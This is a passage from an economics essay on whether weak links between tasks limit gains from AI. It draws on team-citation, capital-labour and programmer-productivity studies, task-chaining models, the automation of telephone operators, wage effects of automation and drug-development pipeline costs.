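Citations can reveal the exponent. If two scientists' solo papers typically earn 1 and 9 units of impact, their joint papers should earn about 5 units under the arithmetic mean, 3 under the geometric mean, and 1.8 under the harmonic mean, after adjusting for the general benefit of teamwork, which is estimated from pairs of equally good scientists.

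The results were typically close to the harmonic mean, so a team's impact depended more on its less-cited members. In the example, doubling the weaker scientist's index would raise the pair's impact by 82%, compared with 5% for doubling the stronger one's. Teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members grew. In every field of science and patenting, people tended to work with others whose indices were similar to their own, as Kremer's matching argument implies.

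Ahmadpoor and Jones tested the index on papers and patents they had not used to estimate it. The index predicted the impact of this work better than existing measures of individual performance did, and it was also better at identifying members of the US National Academy of Sciences. These results support the index more strongly than they support any particular value of θ.

Benjamin Jones later summarised the results as a θ of about −1 in the median field, equivalent to σ = ½, and wrote that a θ below zero "appears universally" across hundreds of fields. In the 2019 paper, the universal claim is only that the exponent is below 1. An exponent of 0.5, for example, still gives the weaker member more influence than a simple average would, but it puts no ceiling on what the stronger member can achieve. The paper is therefore good evidence that research teams' results depend more on their weaker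 members in every field, but less good evidence that every field has a ceiling.

In its patent regressions, *Two sides of the same coin* associates star inventors with higher technological impact and lower novelty. The higher impact is compatible with a harmonic mean, under which a strong colleague still helps. Two scientists who each have an index of 1 would produce 1 unit, and replacing one with a scientist of index 9 would raise this to 1.8. A test of weak links has to compare the gain from a better star with the gain from a better junior colleague.

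How professors divide their time and ideas could also explain some of the pattern. An eminent professor may put little time into a student's paper, or may give the student a safe and minor question. The paper would then have about as much impact as the student's other work, and the professor would seem unable to make up for a weak colleague when in fact they hadn't really tried. Citations alone can't easily separate this from true dependence between the two people's tasks.

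### From teammates to machines

Benjamin Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the 2019 estimates come from differences between people, while the AI model depends on what happens when machines improve. He argues that "the same analytic principles apply". That is true of the method, since an economist can vary any input and see how the result changes, but the estimates may be different for machines.

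Teammates can cover for one another, which would make the dependence between tasks look weaker than it is. If a good statistician redoes a weak colleague's analysis, the paper can still succeed, though it would have failed with the bad analysis. On this argument, the θ for tasks should be lower than the θ for people.

On the other hand, tasks that machines can do in quantity may be easier to substitute than talent. A person's index measures the quality of that person's work, and a second mediocre mathematician rarely makes up for the lack of a good one. Much of what machines offer is quantity, such as a thousand more simulations, which can sometimes replace laboratory tests.

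The unit of measurement also affects the estimate. Suppose citations rise with the square of a paper's quality, so that doubling the quality of everyone's work quadruples the paper's citations. An exponent of −1 on the citation index would then correspond to an exponent of −2 on the quality of the work, and σ would be a third instead of a half. A change of units like this can't turn a negative exponent positive, so the evidence that a ceiling exists is stronger than the evidence for how high it is.

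The height also depends on extrapolation, because the formula assumes that σ stays the same however unequal the inputs become. Scientists' citation rates vary widely, but a machine may do a task at a millionth of what a person would cost. A formula that fits teams of people could be badly wrong at that ratio.

Jones offers some arguments that don't rely on teams. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts as a harmonic mean, which gives θ = −1 exactly, though only for work done in sequence. He also suggests asking whether one failed task ruins the whole result. If it does, θ must be zero or lower. But when θ is zero, tasks combine as a geometric mean, so a field can be very sensitive to mistakes and still gain without limit from improving a single task.

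A third argument draws on the effects of earlier tools. Jones cites a discussion by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers radically improved important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important work. One reason may be that new instruments create new tasks for people. People's continuing role helps explain why progress did not explode, but this argument is partly about how many tasks machines do, rather than about σ.

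A single value is unlikely to fit every kind of work. The study of Danish manufacturers described earlier found an exponent of about −1.5 in some industries and 3.75 in others. A θ of −1 is a reasonable starting point for research, but an estimate from the field in question would be much better.

### Workers and capital

Economists have spent much longer studying the related question of how readily firms replace workers with machines, buildings and other capital when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ = 0.3 on this literature and cite three recent estimates.

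- Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, combined the results of many earlier studies. The average published estimate was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for the tendency to publish some results more readily than others and for problems with the methods.
- Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up an estimate for American manufacturing from data on individual plants. Their range was 0.5 to 0.7.
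- Alwyn Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, allowed for materials and other intermediate inputs as well as capital and labour, and found 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ between tasks, because the estimates also include the effect of automation. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If people and machines keep their current tasks, a firm can only shift its mix toward the tasks machines do. With σ = 0.3, this raises capital per worker by about 3%. But the firm can also give machines some tasks that people used to do. If this adds another 2%, capital per worker rises by about 5% in total, and an economist would report an elasticity of about 0.5, even though σ is 0.3.

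The reasoning is sound within the model, but it leaves a wide range of possible values for σ. If the true bound is 0.7, σ could be anywhere below that, and the gain from perfecting a third of the economy could be anything up to 2.6-fold. In their baseline, Jones and Tonetti set σ equal to the lowest of the three estimates, so the baseline results depend heavily on the correction from 0.9 to 0.3.

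The bound also becomes less reliable over decades. A hospital that faces higher wages this year can buy some equipment, but it can't redesign its wards or retrain its nurses that quickly. Over 20 years, it could reorganise the work to need less of whatever has become expensive. σ may therefore be higher in the long run, and an estimate based on a few years of data would not be an upper bound on its long-run value.

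Studies over longer periods have the opposite problem, because they include more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation, machines become vastly more productive, yet capital's share of income settles at about 36% because machines keep taking over tasks. Someone who knew only the shares would conclude that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 1, although σ between tasks was 0.3 throughout. Tasks could therefore depend strongly on one another even if a long-run estimate were near 1, and a short-run estimate of 0.3 does not establish that this dependence will last.

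These estimates are also an imperfect guide to AI because they compare everything capital does with everything people do. AI may soon do most office work but little physical work, and thinking and handling objects may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than labour and capital were in the past.

### What businesses pay for computers

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computers became more widespread.

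When σ is below 1, the extra computing that firms buy does not make up for its lower price, so computing's share of income falls. That share has fallen since 2000, as it would in an economy with weak links.

A fall in computing's share is much better evidence that σ is below 1 than of how far below it is. If computing became 90% cheaper relative to everything else and did the same tasks as before, a σ of 0.3 would mean a drop in its share from 4.3% to about 0.9%. A drop to only 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.84, at which perfecting a third of the economy could raise output roughly eightfold.

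Jones and Tonetti can reply that computers also took over new tasks, and that each one raised computers' share, offsetting part of the fall from lower prices. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when computing was becoming cheaper too. But because the two effects are opposed, we can't work out the size of each from the share alone. If the share rose again because firms bought computers for AI, that would not refute a low σ either.

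The fall may also have causes other than substitution. Measuring from 2000 exaggerates the trend, because that year was the peak of the dot-com boom, when many firms bought equipment they turned out not to need. Measured from the 3.7% before the boom, the fall is about half as large. The official data cover information-processing equipment, and firms may have moved some of their spending to software, or bought machines with built-in computers that statisticians count in other categories.

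Statisticians also have to estimate what firms implicitly pay to use equipment they own, partly from how quickly it loses value. If computers lost value fastest in the late 1990s, the estimated payments would have risen in those years and fallen afterwards. Jones and Tonetti do not test these alternatives. The falling share fits their view, but showing that weak links caused it would require a breakdown by type of equipment and by task.

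### Programmers who use AI

Software development allows a more direct test, because many of its intermediate steps are recorded. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit", then bundles commits into a "pull request", a request for colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time, the developers package the code as a "release" for people to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. Programmers tend to adopt a tool when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, when fewer people were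 privately using such tools. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI and found very small effects.

The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
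| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that developers reported doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day", but most of that gain had disappeared by the time software reached users.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a chain of CES functions to these figures, in which each stage combines the output of the one before with more human effort. The best fit was a σ of about 0.25. At that value, if code from the previous stage accounts for half of a stage's cost, an unlimited supply of code would raise the stage's output by only 26%. The estimate of σ is close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, and is based on data about AI rather than older machines.

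The estimate is less solid than the match suggests, because the 180% and the 30% describe different groups of people. The researchers measured each change relative to a developer's own past output, so the estimate for releases excludes anyone who had made none in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the estimate for commits covers about 57,000 developers, and the estimate for releases only about 7,300. Developers who release software regularly are probably more active, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised commits less among active developers. The gap between commits and releases may therefore be narrower within the smaller group.

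Averaging percentages also gives a lot of weight to people who did little before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only about 11%.

The units may also have changed. AI can write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, which raises the number of lines without producing anything more useful. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to its schedule and put more into each release. Both changes would widen the gap between the amount of code and the number of releases, even if no human task were slowing the work.

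He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months with the help of AI.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others at the company in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The remaining growth came from changes that affected all developers at once, which might include AI.

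The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase seems to be real work, though He and colleagues did not measure releases, sales or the value of the code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second estimate is uncertain. The difference suggests that old code can itself be a weak link.

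Review was the step under most strain. The number of pull requests in the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Careful human review was not an absolute limit on how much code the company could merge, because machines did more of the checking and people did less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

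Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly encouraging. But some faults take years to show, and review also teaches colleagues how the code works. It is therefore unclear whether the company removed a weak link or only delayed the harm from neglecting one.

### A lasting limit or a delay

The gap between code and releases could be temporary. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for only about 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, and someone who started an ambitious project in the first week might not have finished by then. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its target, even with a deadline and no limit on spending for AI tools. If the problem is delay, releases should catch up as projects mature, but if later stages are a lasting limit, the gap should remain until AI can do those stages too.

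The limit already seems to move as tools improve. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%. Adding agents that could prepare commits and pull requests brought the total increase to 30%. Demirer and colleagues expect further gains if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over work closer to the release. These gains would not require a change in σ.

After release, software still has to find users. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover the good ones, and the data can't distinguish the two. Programmers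 can hand more of their reviewing to machines within a year, as He and colleagues' company did, but better coding tools don't give users more time to try new apps.

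## What automating one task does to the value of the others

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs often start from a list of tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, the best-known example, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains that economists usually average the task scores and treat the average as the effect on the whole job. This assumes that automating one task doesn't change the worker's output in the others.

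### Time for the remaining tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the task qualities are multiplied together, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

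Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a job has four tasks, and the quality of each is the square root of the share of the day the worker spends on it. If the worker spends a quarter of the day on each task, each has a quality of 0.5, and output, the product of the four qualities, is 0.0625. Machines with a quality of 0.5 then take over the tasks one by one.

| Tasks machines do | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output |
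|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 4 | none left | 0.0625 |

The first machine raises output by 54%, and two machines double it, even though the machines are no better at their tasks than the worker was before automation. Adding up the tasks one at a time would predict no change, because it leaves out the time the worker can move to the remaining tasks. The third machine adds nothing, because it does its task worse than the worker had been doing it, which cancels the worker's improvement on the last task. The fourth halves output, since the worker has no tasks left to spend the freed time on.

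In Gans and Goldfarb's own version, as Imas sets it out, quality is proportional to time, which makes the focus effect stronger. If machines of quality m take over k of n tasks, output rises when

m > q₀ · ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

where q₀ is the worker's quality on each task before automation. In a job with four tasks, machines that take over one task need to be only 42% as good as the worker was. They need to be 50% as good if they take over two tasks, and 63% as good if they take over three.

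Firms also have to pay for the machines, so a small change in their price or quality can take a firm from buying none to buying several at once. Suppose each machine is twice as good as the worker was, and call the original output 1. Output is then 4.7 with one machine, 16 with two and 32 with three. If a machine costs 11, the firm buys none, since three would cost 33 and add only 31. At a price of 10, it buys all three, although one machine alone would lose money. In the square-root illustration, however, the first machine adds more than the second, so a firm would buy them one at a time.

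The effect of automating one task on the cost of the others can also depend on how much a firm knows about its workers. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models workers who know which tasks they prefer and a firm that does not. Automating one task makes the others cheaper if this knowledge gap is small, but can make them more expensive if it is large.

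### Chains of steps with one check at the end

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the order of the tasks makes no difference. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that it matters a great deal. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but needs to check only the last one when AI does several neighbouring steps. A data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report.

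In the model, AI keeps trying until its work passes the check. If one check takes t minutes and the steps succeed independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, a chain takes an average of t/(q₁ · q₂ · …) minutes of human time. The table uses one of the paper's examples, with minutes as the unit of time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Average checking time if AI does only this step |
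|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If a firm chose who does each step separately, it would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, and the work would take 35.4 minutes. But the average falls to 15.6 minutes if AI does all three and the person checks only the last, even though the chain fails about three times in four. The firm should give AI the second step, although a person would do it in about half the time, because otherwise the person would also have to do or check the time-consuming first step.

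Two jobs with the same tasks can therefore benefit differently from AI. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, AI is not worth using, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Their earlier draft gives teaching as an example. A lecturer could hand over a block of preparation, such as background research and slides, but a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student.

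Small improvements in AI can also suddenly change who does what. In another example, a job has an easy step and a hard one, and AI's success rate on the easy step measures its general quality. The firm uses no AI until this rate reaches 50%, then gives it the easy step. At about 92%, the firm gives it both steps as a chain. Total time starts to fall much faster at that point, though it does not jump. Raising the rate from 50% to 92% saves less than four minutes, while raising it from 92% to 100% saves more than six.

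These results assume that attempts take little time or money and that checks are reliable. Demirer and colleagues assume that a check on the last step catches any earlier mistake and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. They note that a small extra cost for each step would not undermine their reasoning, but in a laboratory that cost may be large. The three-step chain needs about four attempts on average, which is fine for drafting reports but could be prohibitively expensive if one of the steps is an animal experiment.

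### Do people use AI in chains?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O*NET, the standard American database of work, and used records of conversations with Claude to see which of them people had AI do. They also needed to know the order in which people do the tasks. O*NET does not list this, so they asked a language model to arrange them. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order themselves.

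Tasks done by AI came in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in randomly shuffled data, but most runs contained only one task. Demirer and colleagues then compared similar tasks in different occupations. After allowing for the type of occupation or task, they found that people were four to six percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one just before or after. This difference is sizeable because AI did only 13% of all the tasks. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference.

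The evidence is mixed on whether AI does less of the work when the tasks suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share where suitable steps were more dispersed. The occupation data showed no detectable effect, although the February draft had reported one. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the recorded order of the business steps is more accurate than the language model's ordering of occupational tasks. That is reasonable, but the business data are also imperfect, because the researchers had to guess how suitable each step was for AI from the most similar O*NET task.

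All of these results are associations, and they can't show whether people skipped the checks between steps, which is where the savings in the model come from. Someone who uses AI for two neighbouring tasks may still check both, and neighbouring tasks may just use the same files and software. The data support the view that people use AI for groups of tasks, but provide little evidence of how much time the grouping saves.

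### Eighty-nine years to replace telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by hand. An inventor devised a mechanical switch in March 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. The company replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies why this took so long.

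AT&T had good reason to automate quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so large cities were becoming very hard to serve by hand. Company records show that AT&T knew this by the early 1900s.

But AT&T had built the rest of its business, including equipment, prices, billing and customer relations, around its operators. A machine that could connect calls was of little use until the company had adapted the machine and the business to each other. Feigenbaum and Gross call work of this kind an "integral task". Using census records and the dates when cities changed over between 1910 and 1940, they found that automation brought fewer operators but more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors.

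Ties between tasks mainly explain the first 30 years. Cost explains more of the other 59, because mechanical switching paid off in big cities long before it did in small rural exchanges. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the work. AT&T was also unusual in being a regulated monopoly, although Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it reasons to invest in machinery. They note that some technologies, such as hybrid seed corn and antibiotics, spread quickly because users had to change little else. The telephone case therefore shows that ties between tasks can delay automation for decades, but it can't establish how common such delays are.

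### What exposure scores leave out

Two occupations with similar exposure to automation can have opposite outcomes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did many routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%.

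Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the expert part of a job or the simple part. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of software that takes over routine bookkeeping and leaves a clerk to deal with clients and unusual cases. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so it pays better. If software instead takes over the hardest part, more people can do the job and it pays less. Evidence from two occupations can't establish this as a general rule, and other changes, such as growth in warehousing, may have raised demand for inventory clerks.

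Demand also determines how many people keep their jobs. If automation doubles each worker's output and the price falls by half, a firm needs the same number of workers only if customers buy twice as much. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers would buy about 41% more, and the firm would need 29% fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm would need 41% more workers.

Exposure scores can be most misleading for jobs with few tasks. Imas compares a long-haul truck driver, who mainly drives, with a management consultant, whose seven or eight tasks include research, slides and dealing with clients. The consultant has the higher score, but would still have a job if the slides were automated, while the driver may have none if the driving is. The firm also gains more from automating the driving, because it then saves the driver's whole wage.

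Counting tasks or cases can also hide how much work each one takes. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that success on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. If AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% used to take half of the staff's time, AI can save at most half of that time. Gans concludes that exposure scores help show where to look, but that a forecast must also consider what work remains, who can do it and whether demand will grow.

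### Testing and judgement in a laboratory

In the multiplicative model, better hypotheses make good testing more valuable, along with the people and equipment that provide it. Suppose a research project succeeds only if its hypothesis is right and its test works, and 10% of hypotheses are right. Raising the test's reliability from 50% to 60% then adds one success per 100 projects. If AI raises the share of right hypotheses to 20%, the same improvement in testing adds two.

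The focus mechanism may be weaker in a laboratory than in a one-person job. A biologist who no longer has to read hundreds of papers for ideas can design experiments more carefully. But a theorist with spare time may not know how to run a mass spectrometer, and closer attention doesn't make cells grow faster. When different specialists do each stage, the laboratory has to retrain people or change whom it hires before it gets the full benefit.

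Choosing what to test might also be an integral task, because it affects which materials a laboratory orders, which safety approvals it needs and how it divides its staff's time. An AI that proposes ten times as many experiments may achieve little until the laboratory has reorganised around it.

The premium on human judgement may be temporary. Coey (2026) recalls that from 2005 to about 2014, the best chess players working with AI could beat both the best AI and the best unaided players. After that, adding a person no longer helped. Coey expects people who provide taste and judgement to prosper while these remain bottlenecks. That period may already be ending in AI research, given how well Claude did on the TasteVal tasks. Human judgement may stay valuable for longer in fields with slow or ambiguous results, where AI has less to learn from.

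### Pay when the last human task goes

Gans and Goldfarb's result that pay can rise applies to partial automation. In the four-task illustration, three machines produce nothing without a worker to do the last task, so the firm could pay that worker up to 0.125, less the cost of the machines. Once a fourth machine of the same quality exists, the firm could produce 0.0625 without the worker. If the machines cost almost nothing, the most the firm would pay the worker falls by half, even if it never buys the fourth machine.

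Better machines make both the rise and the fall in the worker's value larger. If the three machines become perfect, output with the worker rises to 1, 16 times what the worker produced alone. If a perfect machine then takes over the fourth task, the worker adds nothing. Gans accepts that pay becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. High pay for the last human task also gives firms a strong reason to automate it. One reader of Imas's essay suggested that white-collar workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

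Pay need not fall to zero across the whole economy, however. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, compares two simple models. While some tasks still need people, an extra worker adds α·Y/L, where Y is output, L is the number of workers and α is the share of income that goes to their tasks. If output doubles with the same workforce, a worker's contribution doubles too. Once computers can do everything, output is

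Y = A · (Q + κ·L)

where Q is the stock of computing power, κ is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is output per unit of computing power. An extra worker now adds A·κ, however large the economy becomes. Suppose workers at first do as much as all the computers, so they earn half of all income. If computing power then grows 99-fold, each worker still earns the same amount, but together they earn only 1% of income.

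In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), a Yale economist finds that average wages would be higher after full automation than before it, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Land and energy are scarce too, and their owners could take much of the gain. Even if average wages rise, people whose skills were valuable only because machines lacked them could suffer large losses.

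Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) takes Gans and Goldfarb's paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The paper offers only limited support for this, because labour's share can fall even if the people who keep their jobs earn more. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a case in which total labour income collapses near full automation but average pay in the surviving jobs does not. If 99% of jobs disappeared and pay in the rest tripled, for example, total labour income would fall by 97%.

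In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income instead approaches 100% if some essential tasks always need people, because everything machines make becomes so cheap. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in whether they assume that any essential task will always need people, and a score for the tasks AI can do today does not show which assumption is right.

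## Whether faster early research yields more medicines

Drug development is a good test of whether better early-stage research eases bottlenecks in later stages, because the stages come in a fixed order and companies know how many projects survive each one. AI has so far helped most with choosing a target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and designing a compound to act on it. Some companies now do this work in about a year instead of several. Faster early research will yield many more medicines only if companies can test the extra compounds or if the compounds do better in the tests.

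### The stages of drug development

Once researchers have a target, they look for a compound that affects it, improve the compound, and test it on cells and animals. Trials in people follow, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the official American description of each phase. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dose. Phase 2 takes up to two years and tests the drug in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The company then applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

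The trade group BIO's success rates for thousands of programmes between 2011 and 2020 imply that about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. In its data, 52% passed Phase 1, 29% passed Phase 2, 58% passed Phase 3, and 91% of those that reached the regulator won approval. The FDA's rounded figures are higher for Phase 1, at about 70%, and much lower for Phase 3, at 25% to 30%. Cancer drugs do worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% get through all three phases, which together take 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including failures and the cost of capital.

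### The cost of one approved drug

A company has to start many projects to get one drug, and it pays for the failures too. If cᵢ is the cost of taking one project through stage i, and pᵢ is the chance that the project passes, the average cost per approved drug is

C = c₁/(p₁·p₂·…·pₙ) + c₂/(p₂·…·pₙ) + … + cₙ/pₙ

The formula divides each stage's cost by the chance of success from that stage onward. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly applied it to industry figures in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). Their cost figures are now old, but the proportions are still useful.

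| Stage | Years | Cost per project ($ million) | Chance of passing | Projects needed per approval | Cost per approval ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an active compound | 1.0 | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | 24 |
| First improvements | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 49 |
| Final design | 2.0 | 10 | 85% | 14.6 | 146 |
| Animal and safety tests | 1.0 | 5 | 69% | 12.4 | 62 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 |
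| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 |

The total is $873 million and 13.5 years. At BIO's lower success rates, the same costs per project would give about $1.2 billion.

Investors also want a return on money they put in a decade before any sales. With a cost of capital of 11% a year, Paul and colleagues' total rises to $1,778 million, and the share of the first four stages rises from 32% to 46%. ProMarket says that trials and their failures, not discovery, account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion it takes to bring a drug to market. That is true of the money companies pay out, but the split is closer to even once the cost of capital is included.

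### Three ways AI could help

Suppose AI halves the cost of the first four stages. The cost per approval falls by $140 million, or 16%.

Suppose instead that a company doubles its number of candidates and each costs as much as before. Twice as many projects enter every stage, and the company gets twice as many drugs for twice the money, so the cost per drug doesn't change. If the company can't afford more trials, the extra candidates yield no extra drugs unless it can tell which candidates are better, as in the earlier example of many projects competing for three places. If AI supplies the extra candidates free, each candidate costs half as much on average, so the saving per drug is the same as if early-stage cost had halved.

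The third possibility is that AI finds better targets, so 50% of drugs pass Phase 2 instead of 34%. The company then needs fewer projects in Phase 2 and in every stage before it, and the cost per approval falls by 22%.

| Change | Cost per approval ($ million) | Including cost of capital ($ million) | Approvals from $10 billion of direct spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 873 | 1,778 | 11.5 |
| Early-stage cost halves | 733 | 1,366 | 13.6 |
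| Twice as many candidates at the same unit cost | 873 | 1,778 | 11.5 |
| Phase 2 success rises to 50% | 683 | 1,325 | 14.6 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 68% | 576 | 1,070 | 17.4 |

With the cost of capital included, halving early-stage cost is worth almost as much as raising Phase 2 success to 50%, so cheaper discovery matters substantially. But an equal proportional improvement in Phase 2 success matters more, whatever numbers go into the formula, because doubling the success rate halves the cost of Phase 2 and of everything before it, including the early stages.

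The first four stages take 5.5 of the 13.5 years, so even if they were instant, trials and review would still take eight years. Each drug would arrive sooner, but the number arriving each year would eventually return to its old level unless the company also started more projects or more of them succeeded.

### Eroom's law

Early-stage research has become much cheaper in the past, yet drugs still became more expensive. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly eightyfold by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that over the same period, many of the technologies that people thought important became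 hundreds, thousands or even a billion times more efficient.

The 2012 paper proposed several causes. Regulators had become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies had tended to add staff and money without much thought about the return. A new drug had to beat all the effective older ones, which become very cheap once their patents expire. Companies had also put too much trust in testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated targets. The first three causes would reduce the effect of almost any improvement in discovery, though none of the four implies that faster discovery is harmful.

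The trend may have ended. Approvals have risen since about 2010. Michael Ringel and colleagues, cited by Scannell and colleagues, attribute the rise partly to genetic evidence about targets, a focus on genetically simple rare diseases, and managers who care more about finding out whether a drug works than about moving it forward. These changes help companies choose better candidates rather than make more of them.

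### When a better test beats more candidates

Scannell and James Bosley suspect that the tests companies use to choose candidates became worse at it, by enough to cancel the gains in efficiency. They use the term "decision tool" for anything that ranks candidates before people can test them properly, such as an experiment on mice, an AI model or a committee's judgement. A tool's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and the candidates' real benefit to patients, which is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for a useless one.

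In their model, researchers have many candidates, very few of which would help anyone, and take forward those with high scores. The table shows a simple case in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company takes forward only the top scorer.

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 29% | 49% |
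| 1,000,000 | 23% | 42% | 66% |

(Each entry is the chance that the top scorer is good, if scores and benefits both follow a normal distribution.)

For a company that tests 10,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, raising the correlation to 0.6 lifts the chance from 9% to 17%. Testing ten times as many candidates lifts it only to 15%, because a weak test gives some poor candidates very high scores by luck, and a larger pool contains more of these as well as more good candidates. But for a company that starts with 1,000 candidates, the two changes help about equally. Scannell and Bosley also claim only that a better test often helps more than a larger pool.

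Each kind of improvement increases the benefit of the other. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates adds six percentage points when the correlation is 0.5 and 19 when it is 0.7. An AI system that designs millions of compounds therefore helps a company much more if the company already has a good test.

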